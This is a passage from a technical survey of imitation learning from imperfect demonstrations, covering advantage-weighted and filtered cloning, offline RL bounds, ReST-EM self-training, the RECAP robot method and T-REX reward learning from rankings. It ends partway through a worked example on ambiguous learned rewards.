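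Engineers rarely know the true advantages, and the methods in this family differ mainly in how they estimate them. Reward-weighted regression, from 2007, uses the return instead, weighting each action by exp(return/b). Within one situation this makes no difference, because subtracting the average return changes every weight by the same factor, but it matters when a network learns many situations at once. Suppose every action in an easy situation earns about 10 points, while actions in a hard one earn 0 or 1. At b = 1, each action in the easy situation gets about 8,000 times the weight of a successful action in the hard one, so training concentrates on the situation where the choice hardly matters.

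MARWIL (2018) uses the recorded return minus a learned estimate of the average return from the same situation. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, call it the first version they know of from the deep-learning era. Its developers applied it to robot soccer and online battle games.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) uses a similar estimate and also reuses data from earlier versions of the policy. When the learner collected its own data, AWR scored 5,067 on Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, while reward-weighted regression scored 181. Performance fell noticeably when Peng and colleagues removed either the subtraction or the older data. They also trained AWR only on recorded data, with a million steps per task, and it matched or beat the policies that had produced the data.

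Two methods from 2020, AWAC and critic-regularised regression (CRR), replace the recorded return with a critic, a network that predicts how much reward will follow an action. In *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020), the critic compares the demonstrated action with several actions sampled from the learner's current policy. CRR then either applies the exponential weight or keeps only the actions with a positive advantage. AWAC uses the exponential weight and was designed to speed up later training on new attempts. *How to Spend Your Robot Time* (2022) notes that the two methods are equivalent on a fixed set of recordings.

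Because CRR compares each action with the current policy, its yes-or-no filter gets stricter as the learner improves. In the three-action example, the filter first drops the action worth 0, which raises the learner's average to 1.25. The action worth 1 is now below average, so the filter drops it too, and the average rises to 2.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from 2021, changes how the critic learns. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) describes it as combining exponential weights with expectile regression. An expectile is a kind of average that can be weighted towards high values. In the example, the ordinary average is 0.5, and the expectile at a setting of 0.9 is about 1.17. IQL therefore estimates an action's value on the assumption that better-than-typical actions will follow.

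### Lucky attempts and overestimated actions

A good return can come from luck. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-armed gambling machine. One arm pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other always pays 0.9. Two-thirds of the recorded plays use the risky arm, so plain imitation earns 0.63 on average.

If we keep only the top third of plays by return, we keep only the risky arm's wins. A learner that copies them always plays the risky arm and earns 0.5, less than it would earn without filtering. Exponential weighting by recorded returns has the same problem. Sharpening the weighting can make the choice worse, since lowering b from 1 to 0.1 raises how often the learner plays the risky arm from 60% to 73%.

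An accurate critic would avoid this by averaging the risky arm's wins and losses. It would value that arm at 0.5 and the safe one at 0.9. At b = 0.1, the learner would then play the safe arm 96% of the time.

But critics also make errors. A critic usually learns partly from its own predictions about the next step, so one overestimate can spread to earlier steps, and without new attempts nothing corrects it. Wang and colleagues found that as training went on, the critic tended to score poor actions in the data higher relative to the learner's own choices, so CRR copied more of them even as its policy improved.

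Grigsby and Qi tested an extreme case in Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. When they mixed expert actions with nine times as many random ones, an agent trained with advantage filtering still learned the task. When they replaced the random actions with deliberately bad ones, such as turning back just before the top, the standard filter failed. They attribute this to the critic overestimating bad actions that were repeated in the same situations. A person who repeats the same mistake could create a similar problem, although the experiment used a simplified task and an artificial demonstrator.

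Even without deliberate sabotage, many advantages are close to zero, so small errors in the critic can flip an action between "keep" and "drop" from one moment to the next.

### How strict the filter should be

A strict filter copies fewer bad actions but has less data to learn from. Wang and colleagues saw both effects. On Cartpole, where the learner must swing up and balance a pole, the yes-or-no filter scored 860 and exponential weighting 664. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to run, the order reversed:

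| Method | Share of actions used | Score on humanoid running |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 100% | 382 |
| Exponential weighting | All, with unequal weights | 586 |
| Keep actions better than the policy's average | 10–12% | 412 |
| Keep actions better than the policy's best sample | 2–5% | 226 |

The strictest filter did worse than no filter. Wang and colleagues suggest that it left too little data to learn such a complicated movement, while a few good examples are enough for simple tasks.

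Brandfonbrener and colleagues' quantile filtering lets the user choose how much data to keep. It samples actions from a model of the demonstrators, estimates each action's value, and keeps only the recorded actions whose estimated value is above a chosen percentile of the samples. A setting of 0.9 keeps about the best 10% of the actions in each situation. Because the method compares actions only within the same situation, some examples of a hard situation remain even if every attempt at it went badly.

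They compared this hard filter with soft exponential weighting, plain imitation and keeping the attempts with the best returns. The comparison used 12 D4RL datasets, covering three simulated bodies and four levels of data quality. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. Averaging their results over the three bodies gives:

| Source of the data | Plain imitation | Best attempts only | Soft weighting | Hard filtering |
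|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Medium policy | 53.5 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 65.7 |
| Mixed data from training a medium policy | 27.9 | 58.9 | 61.7 | 63.3 |
| Medium and expert policies together | 62.9 | 103.6 | 103.2 | 104.9 |

Hard filtering beat soft weighting on nine of the 12 datasets, but usually by a small margin. Using scores at all made a much bigger difference than the choice between the two. When the data mixed medium and expert attempts, keeping only the best attempts worked about as well as the more complicated methods. Keeping the best attempts helped much less when they all came from one medium policy, probably because none were excellent. Every method did badly on random data.

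These results somewhat overstate how well the methods with adjustable settings perform. The researchers tried four settings for each method and reported the best one, which they identified by running the trained policies. Someone who can't run test attempts would have to guess which setting to use.

Guessing b is risky. Grigsby and Qi tested nine versions of exponential weighting on three D4RL tasks and found that success on one task was a poor guide to success on another. The version with the highest return on the walking task (4,509) had the lowest return on the hopping task (26, compared with 3,622 for the best version). They used yes-or-no filters for the rest of their experiments.

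### Finding good actions in bad attempts

A failed attempt can still contain good decisions. Grigsby and Qi tested how well advantage filtering could find them. They recorded policies of different abilities on simulated control tasks scored from 0 to 1,000. Their noisiest dataset contained 100,000 steps from experts, 350,000 from middling and good policies, and 6.5 million from poor policies that averaged below 400. Another dataset contained only the 6.5 million poor steps.

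| Task and data | Plain imitation | Advantage filter | Filter with targeted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, some expert data | 69 | 502 | 828 |
| Walker, poor data only | 44 | 467 | 538 |
| Reacher, some expert data | 17 | 947 | 961 |
| Reacher, poor data only | 26 | 936 | 945 |
| Quadruped, some expert data | 99 | 540 | 728 |
| Quadruped, poor data only | 101 | 393 | 746 |

On all three tasks, the best method trained only on poor data scored far above 400, so it beat every policy it had learned from. It could do this by combining good moments from different attempts. Keeping only the best whole attempts can't separate those moments from the mistakes around them.

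The critic typically rejected more than half of the data, sometimes 90%, which can leave only about 50 actions to learn from in a training batch of 512. Grigsby and Qi therefore used targeted sampling, picking actions in proportion to their most recent estimated advantage, while still training the critic on everything. This helped most with noisy data. But on Reacher, when all the data came from good and expert policies, it reduced the score from 451 to 137. The researchers describe this as a risk of overfitting that different settings can correct.

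Another odd Reacher result is that the ordinary filter did much better with mostly poor data (947) than with good and expert data (451). The mostly poor dataset was larger and had more varied behaviour, which may have helped the critic learn what happens after a mistake.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. Offline RL learns from recorded attempts and their rewards without making new attempts. They compare it with imitation using a number C, the largest ratio between how often the best policy would take an action in a situation and how often this appears in the data. C is 1 when the best policy supplied all the data. For tasks with a maximum return of 1, the gap between the learner and the best policy is at most about

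imitation: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N

offline RL: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N,

where H measures the length of the task, S is the number of possible situations and N is the number of recorded steps. These expressions leave out constants and slowly growing factors.

With S = 100, H = 50 and a million recorded steps of perfect data, the limit is 0.005 for imitation and 0.076 for offline RL. If C increases to 1.01, imitation's limit rises to 0.255, while offline RL's stays at 0.076. More data would reduce the limit for offline RL but not the 0.25 that comes from imitating slightly imperfect behaviour. These are worst-case guarantees, so real learners may do much better.

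Kumar and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can do much better than imitation when the data comes from a perfect demonstrator and nothing more is known about the task. Offline RL has an advantage when only a few moments require precision. For example, a robot crossing a wide room can take many routes, but it has to line up carefully with a narrow doorway. Offline RL can learn from rewards that most routes across the room are good enough, while an imitator tries to reproduce the demonstrator's exact route.

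Noisy data can also help, as long as it still covers what the best policy would do. The limit for offline RL then grows with the square root of the task's length, while the limit for filtered imitation grows in proportion to the length. Filtering can bring C closer to 1, but it also reduces N and removes examples of going off course.

Their experiments used conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline RL method that gives low values to actions the data doesn't support. On three simulated robot tasks, they compared imitation of a scripted expert with CQL trained on the same data, and with CQL trained on an equal amount of data that came from a noisy version of the expert and included failures.

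| Task | Imitation, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

In these tasks, the learner performed much better when trained on worse demonstrations, as long as the method had information about which attempts had failed. Dropping the failures would have removed useful information.

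The results were less clear with human demonstrations. On four tasks with a simulated robot hand, CQL did better than imitation at hammering (78.1% against 71.0%), worse at opening a door (79.1% against 86.3%) and about the same at turning a pen. Neither method learned the fourth task, moving an object. Without careful tuning, CQL scored lower than imitation on nine of the 11 expert datasets in the study.

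None of these studies tests the learner that began at 1.8. Their learners started as untrained networks or as copies of the demonstrators, so the results show how much a method can extract from bad data, but not whether it protects skills a learner already has.

### One round of improvement or many

The formula for advantage weighting makes only one step of improvement over the demonstrators, because it scores each action on the assumption that the demonstrators will choose every later action. A chess move that leads to a strong position has a low advantage if the demonstrators usually misplay that position, even though the move would be excellent for a learner that could play the position well.

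Repeating the process fixes this by scoring the actions again under the improved policy. In the three-action example, where nothing happens after the choice, two rounds at b = 1 have the same effect as one round at b = 0.5 and raise the average to 1.59. In longer tasks, each round can also change which actions score well. Kumar and colleagues found that a one-round method did significantly worse than CQL on noisy recordings of Atari games, even after they tuned the one-round method by running it in the games.

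*A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues, 2023) describes one-round methods as simple and stable, though stopping after one round can limit their eventual performance. Many-round methods usually need more computation. Under certain assumptions, including an environment without randomness, the two give the same policy when the many-round method uses a regularisation strength of 1.

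Repetition doesn't help if the value estimates are poor. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested it on mazes in which a simulated ant gets a reward only for reaching the goal. In one medium-sized maze, repetition raised the hard filter's success rate from 13.3% to 60.0%, but exponential weighting went from 0.7% to 0.3%. How a method estimates values can matter more than whether its weights are hard or soft. IQL also uses soft weights, but it reached 71.2% in that maze and up to 47.5% in the large ones, where the hard filter reached at most 12.7%.

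### Judging demonstrations without a reward

All of these methods need rewards, and people often use imitation to avoid specifying them. One solution is to learn the reward. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) trains a reward model, uses it to score both the demonstrations and a larger set of recordings, and then applies CRR's yes-or-no filter. Any error in the reward model affects which actions the learner copies. Other methods learn a reward from people's rankings of attempts.

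It is also possible to estimate the quality of the demonstrations directly. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, describe several earlier approaches:

- IC-GAIL asks people how confident they are that some of the demonstrations are good, and uses their answers to weight the imperfect ones.
- L2D curates mixed recordings using a small number of quality labels. It learns to represent how behaviour unfolds over time, so that it can recognise good demonstrations in different styles.
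- ILEED estimates each demonstrator's skill in different situations without quality labels, but it assumes that unskilled people choose actions uniformly at random.
- RIL looks for the good demonstrations itself, on the assumption that they outnumber the bad ones.

A tutor who always forgets to carry a digit would violate ILEED's assumption, and a group of mostly weak tutors would violate RIL's.

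Pan and colleagues use differences between demonstrators to identify good actions. They assume that everyone mixes the same two policies, one good and one bad, in different proportions. They then train a classifier to predict who produced each recorded action. If skilled demonstrators take an action much more often than unskilled ones, it is probably good.

Suppose Ann uses the good policy for 90% of her actions and Bob for 10%, and they supply equal amounts of data. The classifier should attribute a good action to Ann with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1. In between, the relationship is

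P(Ann) = 0.1 + 0.8 × P(good),

so an action that the classifier attributes to Ann with probability 0.7 has a 75% chance of being good. If Ann and Bob were equally skilled, the classifier's guesses would reveal nothing about quality.

In practice nobody knows the 90% and 10%, so the method starts with random guesses. It trains the classifier, counts how many of each person's actions look good, updates its estimates of their skill and repeats. If everyone ends up with nearly the same estimated skill, it starts again with new guesses.

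The method can separate the two policies but can't determine which is better, so it still needs some human judgement, though very little. The researchers asked an expert to check five actions to settle this, and found that checking one worked about as well.

The learner then practises in a simulator, using the estimated quality of its actions as a reward, and Pan and colleagues keep updating the estimates during practice. They tested the method on simulated walking and swimming tasks with six demonstrators. The good policy supplied 10% to 90% of each demonstrator's actions in the first tests, and only 5% to 15% in later ones. They compared the method with others including GAIL, which trains a learner until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. They gave one version of GAIL only the good actions, to show what perfect filtering could achieve.

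| Task and average share of good actions | Plain imitation | Pan and colleagues' method | GAIL, good actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 50% | 1,342 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah, 50% | 2,318 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Ant, 10% | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah, 10% | 3,754 | 7,335 | 9,194 |

Part of the method's large lead over plain imitation comes from the practice, which plain imitation doesn't get. The comparison with GAIL is fairer because GAIL also gets practice. When half of the actions were good, the method came close to perfect filtering or beat it.

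Similar demonstrators were harder to judge. When the good policy supplied 5% to 15% of the actions, only 43% to 79% of the actions the method first labelled good were in fact good. Updating the labels during practice raised this to between 88% and 99.9%. But the researchers also decided how many actions to label good from the true average share, which an engineer with real recordings wouldn't know.

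Pan and colleagues also used artificial demonstrators, building each one by mixing actions from an early version and the final version of a single trained policy. This setup matches the method's central assumption exactly. Real people differ in habits as well as skill. A classifier might identify Ann by her phrasing or the way she moves a robot arm, and the method could then wrongly treat her style as quality.

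## What if the model imitates its own best attempts?

Filtered and weighted imitation still limits the model to what its demonstrators did. Training the model on its own attempts removes that limit. The model tries a task many times, a checker picks out the successes, and the model trains on those with the usual imitation loss.

### Why the ceiling disappears

A model that copied all of its own attempts would learn nothing, because it already produces them with the right probabilities. Any improvement has to come from the selection. Write p(y) for the probability that the model gives to solution y, and P for the total probability it gives to correct solutions. If it imitates only its correct solutions, the loss is lowest at

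q(y) = p(y) / P for correct solutions, and 0 for all others.

In the quiz, the learner that starts at 90% now has a target of 100% on every question it sometimes gets right. The tutor's 70% doesn't appear in the formula. If the learner finds a good action that no demonstrator took, its examples now include that action.

A model's own correct solutions are also safer to imitate than someone else's. For any distribution q that contains only correct solutions,

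log P ≥ −KL,

where KL is the divergence from q to the model's distribution. When q comes from the model's own filtered solutions, the two sides start out equal. At 90% accuracy the divergence is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so if training reduces it, accuracy on that question can't fall below 90%.

Now suppose the examples are an expert's correct solutions, and training reduces the divergence from 20 to 5. The inequality guarantees only that P is at least e^(−5), or about 0.7%. A model can therefore get much closer to correct expert solutions and still lose most of its accuracy. This is consistent with the harm Mendes and colleagues saw from expert mathematics solutions. Even for a model's own solutions, the guarantee holds only for the training questions and assumes many samples.

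### ReST-EM

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tested this idea on PaLM 2, Google's language models of the time. Their method, ReST-EM, works in rounds:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems from APPS, a coding dataset.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the answer key, or runs each program on test cases, and discards the failures.
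3. The researchers keep at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate.
4. They fine-tune the original model on these solutions and use the result to write the next round's solutions.

Restarting training from the original model each round limits how far the model drifts. When the researchers kept training the previous round's model instead, it did about as well on APPS but much worse on HumanEval, a coding test it had not trained for.

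Models trained on their own solutions clearly outperformed models trained on human-written ones in maths and coding. ReST-EM improved accuracy on MATH by 5.94 percentage points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.34 for the largest. The gains on APPS were 5.6 and 6.4 points.

This comparison favours ReST-EM, because the datasets had one human solution per problem and the model could supply up to ten. Singh and colleagues therefore took about 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved at least once and trained on a single solution to each, either the human one or a randomly chosen correct one from the model. Training on the model's solutions still worked better. Both sets reached the right answers, so the difference must lie in the steps leading to them. They suggest that the model's own solutions are closer to what it would normally write.

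But a model's own solutions aren't always the best ones for it to imitate. A smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the largest model's solutions than from human ones, even with one solution per question. With several per question, it also did better than when it trained on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems. As in the experiments with Qwen models, a model can learn well from a stronger one in the same family.

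Repeating the process helped in maths. The largest model scored 41% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so the later rounds seem to do more than add solutions. These differences are small, though, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat their runs. In another test, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly lower score than training on 2,000, which they attribute to chance variation.

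In coding, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made the model worse on both APPS and HumanEval. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so the model was probably overfitting to a dataset less than a third the size of MATH. Fine-tuning caused no major loss on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks.

Models that already reason well may gain less. In Huang and colleagues' programming experiment, training Qwen3-8B on the best of five of its own attempts avoided the harm done by the teacher's solutions but barely changed its scores.

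### How RECAP learns from failed attempts

ReST-EM discards every solution with a wrong final answer, including any good steps in it. This is quite wasteful for a robot that needs minutes per attempt. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that also trains on its failures. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for two robot arms.

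Their method, RECAP, begins with tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations covering many tasks and robots. The model then imitates demonstrations of one particular task until it is good enough to practise. After that, RECAP repeats four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes control to correct a mistake.
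2. A second network, the value function, trains on every attempt so far, including the failures. It learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and gives very low values to situations that lead to failure.
3. RECAP uses changes in this prediction to estimate each action's advantage, and labels the action positive or negative.
4. The robot model trains on all the actions, with the label as part of its input.

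When the robot is working, its input always contains the positive label. This method is called advantage conditioning because the policy depends on the advantage the user asks for.

To calculate the advantage, RECAP compares two predictions 50 steps apart. Each step costs one point, so the value V of a situation is minus the number of steps the robot is expected to need, and

advantage = −50 + V(after) − V(before).

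Suppose the value function predicts 600 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 520. The advantage is −50 − 520 + 600 = +30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the second prediction is 640, the advantage is −90. An action's advantage can therefore be positive in a failed attempt or negative in a successful one. In one successful laundry attempt, the robot's arm crumpled a shirt it had just folded, and that movement had a negative advantage.

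The researchers usually set the cut-off so that about 40% of the robot's latest actions counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts they lowered this to about 10%, because the robot usually succeeded but was slow. Human corrections always received the positive label, whatever the value function predicted.

### Why RECAP uses labels instead of weights

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) could use the same advantages to weight the imitation loss. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) object in *π∗0.6*, the conference version of the paper, that AWR discards or heavily discounts much of the data. They also wanted to avoid standard RL methods that need the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate because their model produces a movement by gradually refining random noise.

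In theory, though, a yes-or-no label gives the same policy as filtering. By Bayes' rule,

p(action | positive) = p(action) / p(positive) for positive actions, and 0 for negative ones.

A model would learn exactly this by imitating only the positive actions. In the earlier three-action example, labelling the actions worth 1 and 2 points as positive gives the same average, 1.25, as filtering out the action worth 0.

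The argument for keeping the negative actions is that data is limited, and bad attempts can still teach a network how cloth moves or how its arms respond. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), justifies keeping them on the grounds that models generalise best from a lot of data.

RECAP doesn't fully remove the demonstrators' influence, because its data mixes their actions with the robot's. Under ideal conditions, the new policy is at least as good as the mixture as a whole, but it may be worse than the robot's latest policy. To prevent that, the cut-off for counting an action as positive has to be strict enough for the current learner. In the same example, suppose a learner chooses the action worth 2 points 80% of the time and the one worth 1 point 20% of the time, for an average of 1.8. An equal mix of its actions and the demonstrators' averages 1.15. The learner's average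 rises to 2 if only the action worth 2 counts as positive, but falls to 1.64 if the action worth 1 counts too.

### What practice added

Amin and colleagues measured success within a time limit and throughput (successes per hour). The changes below are relative to the robot that had only imitated demonstrations of the task, except where the table lists a particular round.

| Task | Time limit | Throughput | Failures | Final success rate |
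|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Up 50% over two rounds | Already rare | Over 90% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | More than doubled | About halved | Below 90% |
| Double espresso | 200 seconds | More than doubled | About halved | Over 90% |
| Box assembly | 600 seconds | Fell in round one, doubled in round two | Fell in both rounds | About 90% |

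The company's announcement also says that the success rate for espresso more than doubled, but the paper reports only that failures roughly halved.

The T-shirt result is the clearest case of self-imitation because the robots practised without human corrections. Each round consisted of 300 attempts on four robots. Another experiment, also without human corrections, targeted a single mistake, folding a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

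These experiments compare versions of the robot with one another, not with the people who demonstrated the tasks. They show that practice improved on imitation, but not that the robot outperformed those people.

On the T-shirt task, the researchers also trained models on the same data using AWR and a version of PPO, a standard RL algorithm. Both did far worse than RECAP and struggled to improve on the robot's starting performance. AWR's policies succeeded reasonably often but were slow. PPO was stable only when the researchers kept its updates very small.

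The data should have helped the competing methods slightly, since RECAP's improving policies had collected it. But AWR and PPO started from a model trained without advantage labels, while RECAP started from one that had used them throughout its initial training. Some of RECAP's lead may therefore come from that earlier training. PPO also normally relies on a steady supply of new attempts, which this test did not provide.

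Removing the robot's own attempts and keeping only demonstrations and corrections lowered performance on the same task. The researchers say the relative value of practice and corrections varies by task, and using both generally works best.

### Tests by other groups

Two later studies tested similar labels on data that came largely from people. They are evidence about the labels, not about self-imitation.

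In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained robots on successes, failures and recoveries from mistakes. The researchers' own labels record progress from 0 to 1. A person disturbed the robot during some towel-folding trials.

| Training for towel folding | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 40% | 20% |
| All data, no labels | 20% | 20% |
| All data, scores from a separate reward model | 50% | 20% |
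| All data, progress labels | 70% | 70% |

Adding failures and recoveries to the training data made the undisturbed robot much better with labels but worse without them. The main real-world results come from only ten trials per task, but a larger test supports the idea that the label controls behaviour. The robot folded the towel in 22 of 30 trials when the label was set to high progress, and in 14 of 30 when it was set to none.

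Liufu and colleagues also reproduced the part of RECAP that learns from fixed recordings. Across towel folding and pouring water, this method raised average success from 35% to 75% without disturbances and from 20% to 60% with them. The improved robot also had 100 extra recovery recordings, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

The results were less favourable in *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which combined 100 ordinary demonstrations with 100 that contained retries. Plain imitation of this mixture succeeded in 50% of bowl-stacking trials and 3.3% of key-hanging trials. Labels in the style of π∗0.6 left bowl stacking at 50% and raised key hanging to 26.7%.

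The researchers found that in bowl stacking, the labels missed about 29% of the useful moments. They also found that the label had little effect on the robot's movements when it was only a phrase in the prompt. A classifier that predicted the label directly raised success to 70% and 40%. Feeding its label into every layer of the network that produces movements raised success further, to 90% and 56.7%. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so the smaller differences could be chance, but a robot can clearly have useful labels and still use them poorly.

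### Finding the first successes

A model can imitate its own successes only on problems it sometimes solves. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, 32 attempts have an 81% chance of including a correct solution. With a 1% success rate the chance is 27%, and with 0.1% it is 3%. The 5,000 questions in ReST-EM's matched comparison were about two-thirds of the MATH training set, so the other third supplied no examples. The biggest gains came on questions the original model answered correctly 25% to 75% of the time.

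RECAP can learn from good moments in failed attempts, but it still needs some successes to train a useful value function. The robot gets its starting ability from human demonstrations, then discovers new solutions only through random variation in its own movements or human corrections. Amin and colleagues call this way of finding solutions relatively naive.

The corrections can also limit the robot to the demonstrator's skill again. RECAP labels all of them positive, although the researchers acknowledge that experts don't always act optimally. If the robot has become faster than the person correcting it, copying those corrections could slow it down.

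RECAP also collects a batch of attempts before each round of training. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) instead uses RL that keeps updating the robot as it practises delicate work, such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Self-imitation amplifies whatever the checker accepts. Suppose a model solves a problem properly 60% of the time, reaches the right answer by a faulty method 20% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. A checker that tests only the final answer keeps both kinds of correct solution, or 80% of the attempts. After training on these, the model uses the proper method 75% of the time and the faulty one 25% of the time. Its measured accuracy has risen from 80% to 100%, but the faulty method has become more common. Further rounds won't correct this, because the checker now accepts every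 attempt.

This problem appeared in preliminary tests for ReST-EM, when the model was shown the correct answer and asked to write a solution. STaR, an earlier method, used this technique to get examples for problems the model couldn't solve. In the tests, it produced many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning, so ReST-EM left it out. The same problem may also help explain why Qwen3-8B got worse at programming after training on solutions it had written with the teacher's answer in view.

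People judged the robot's attempts by qualities such as how neatly it had folded a shirt or whether it had damaged a box. This catches failures that a simple automatic test would miss, but the value function still has to identify which movements caused them. If the robot grips a coffee filter holder at the wrong angle, it may not fail until it tries to insert the holder into the machine. If the value function detects the problem only then, it will attribute the failure to the insertion instead of the grip.

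### Shrinking variety

In theory, filtering preserves variety among correct solutions. If a model uses one correct method four times as often as another, the ideal target keeps that ratio. In practice, a limited sample can miss rare methods, and low sampling temperatures favour common ones. ReST-EM generated its examples at a temperature of 0.7. At that temperature, if a single token decides between the two methods and the model copies each round's examples perfectly, an 80/20 split becomes 88/12 after one round, 94/6 after two and 98/2 after three.

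A model that loses its less common methods has fewer options when the usual one fails. Singh and colleagues checked for this loss using pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts is correct. The trained model beat the original at every K they tested. Accuracy on MATH when taking the most common answer among 64 attempts also rose, from 44.02% before training to 48.82% after.

So any loss of variety did not cancel the benefit of training, at least over a few rounds. But pass@K doesn't count how many different methods a model uses. The trained model's lead was also usually largest when it had only one attempt, which suggests that much of the gain came from more reliably solving problems it could sometimes solve before training.

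## Can ranked bad demonstrations teach a learner to beat the best of them?

Self-imitation needs a checker to tell good attempts from bad ones. When nobody can write a checker, people may still be able to say which of two attempts is better, and a program can learn a reward from those judgements. Suppose the tutor hands in quizzes with 5, 7 and 9 right answers, and someone ranks them from worst to best. A learner that copies the best quiz gets 9, but one that works out that the ranking follows the number of right answers can aim for 10.

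Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour. Its usual form looks for a reward under which the demonstrator appears close to optimal, so training on that reward leads back to the demonstrator's behaviour. To do better than the demonstrator, the learner needs extra information about which differences in behaviour matter.

### Knowing what counts as better

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) showed that an apprentice can outperform its teacher if it knows only which features are good and which are bad. The paper assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and avoiding collisions, and that the apprentice knows the sign of each weight but not its size. If μ_i(π) is the total amount of feature i that policy π collects, and w_i is the feature's weight, then the return of π is Σ w_i μ_i(π).

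An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng made the apprentice's feature totals match the expert's. Equal totals give equal returns whatever the weights are, so the apprentice does almost as well as the expert and also almost as badly. Syed and Schapire instead look for the policy with the largest guaranteed lead:

v = max over policies π of [ min over weights w of Σ w_i ( μ_i(π) − μ_i(expert) ) ],

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Copying the expert gives a lead of zero, so v can't be negative. If some policy collects more of every good feature than the expert does, v is positive. The apprentice then beats the expert by at least v, minus a small estimation error, whatever the true weights are.

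In a test of the method in a simple driving simulator, one teacher drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. Its apprentice drove just as fast but had only 0.5. Another teacher drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, but its apprentice drove at medium speed and did neither. The feature-matching algorithm reproduced both teachers' collision rates exactly. However, an apprentice with no teacher also drove at medium speed without collisions, so the bad driver's apprentice probably drove well because it was given the signs of the reward weights, not because of the demonstrations.

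If users aren't sure whether a feature is good or bad, they can include both the feature and its negative. Beating the demonstrator on one then means doing worse on the other, so v falls to zero and the apprentice goes back to copying.

### How T-REX learns from a ranking

A ranking can show which direction is better even when nobody has listed the features. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that trains a neural network to give each situation s a reward r(s). The predicted return of a whole run is the sum of these rewards. If run j ranks above run i, and their predicted returns are R_j and R_i, the network's probability for that ranking is

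P(j better than i) = exp(R_j) / ( exp(R_i) + exp(R_j) ).

The loss is the sum of −ln P over all ranked pairs. Dividing the numerator and denominator of P by exp(R_j) turns each term into ln(1 + exp(−(R_j − R_i))), so training increases R_j − R_i, the predicted lead of the better run. The method needs no record of the demonstrator's actions.

Twelve ranked runs give only 66 pairs, so the researchers made more training examples by cutting a snippet from each of two runs and labelling the one from the better run as better. Some of these labels are wrong, because a good run can contain bad moments, but thousands of noisy pairs were enough to train a network on images. In most of the Atari games, the researchers chose snippets so that the one from the better run never started earlier than the other. This improved the results, and it encourages the network to give higher rewards to situations that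 occur late in a game.

Once the reward network is trained, ordinary RL searches for a policy that maximises the network's output. This step doesn't use the demonstrations, so it doesn't limit the learner to their level.

### Two rewards that fit the same ranking

Suppose a walking robot has three recorded runs that lasted 1, 2 and 3 seconds. In each run it moved at one metre per second until it fell over, so the runs also covered 1, 2 and 3 metres. Someone who wants the robot to travel far ranks the longest run first.

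"Go further", which pays one point per metre, explains this ranking. So does "stay alive longer", which pays one point per second. Both give the runs 1, 2 and 3 points, so both have the same loss:

ln(1 + e^−1) + ln(1 + e^−1) + ln(1 + e^−2) = 0.75.

Cutting the runs into snippets doesn't help, because every one-second snippet earns one point under both rewards. A third reward, two points per second minus one point per metre, also gives the runs 1, 2 and 3 points, even though it penalises what the person wanted.

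The rewards come apart when an optimiser tries behaviour that wasn't in the recordings. Suppose an attempt can last 100 seconds and the robot is able to learn any of these behaviours:

| Behaviour | Distance | "Go further" | "Stay alive longer" | Two per second minus one per metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best recorded run | 3 m | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Run forward for 100 seconds | 200 m | 200 | 100 | 0 |
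| Stand still for 100 seconds | 0 m | 0 | 100 | 200 |
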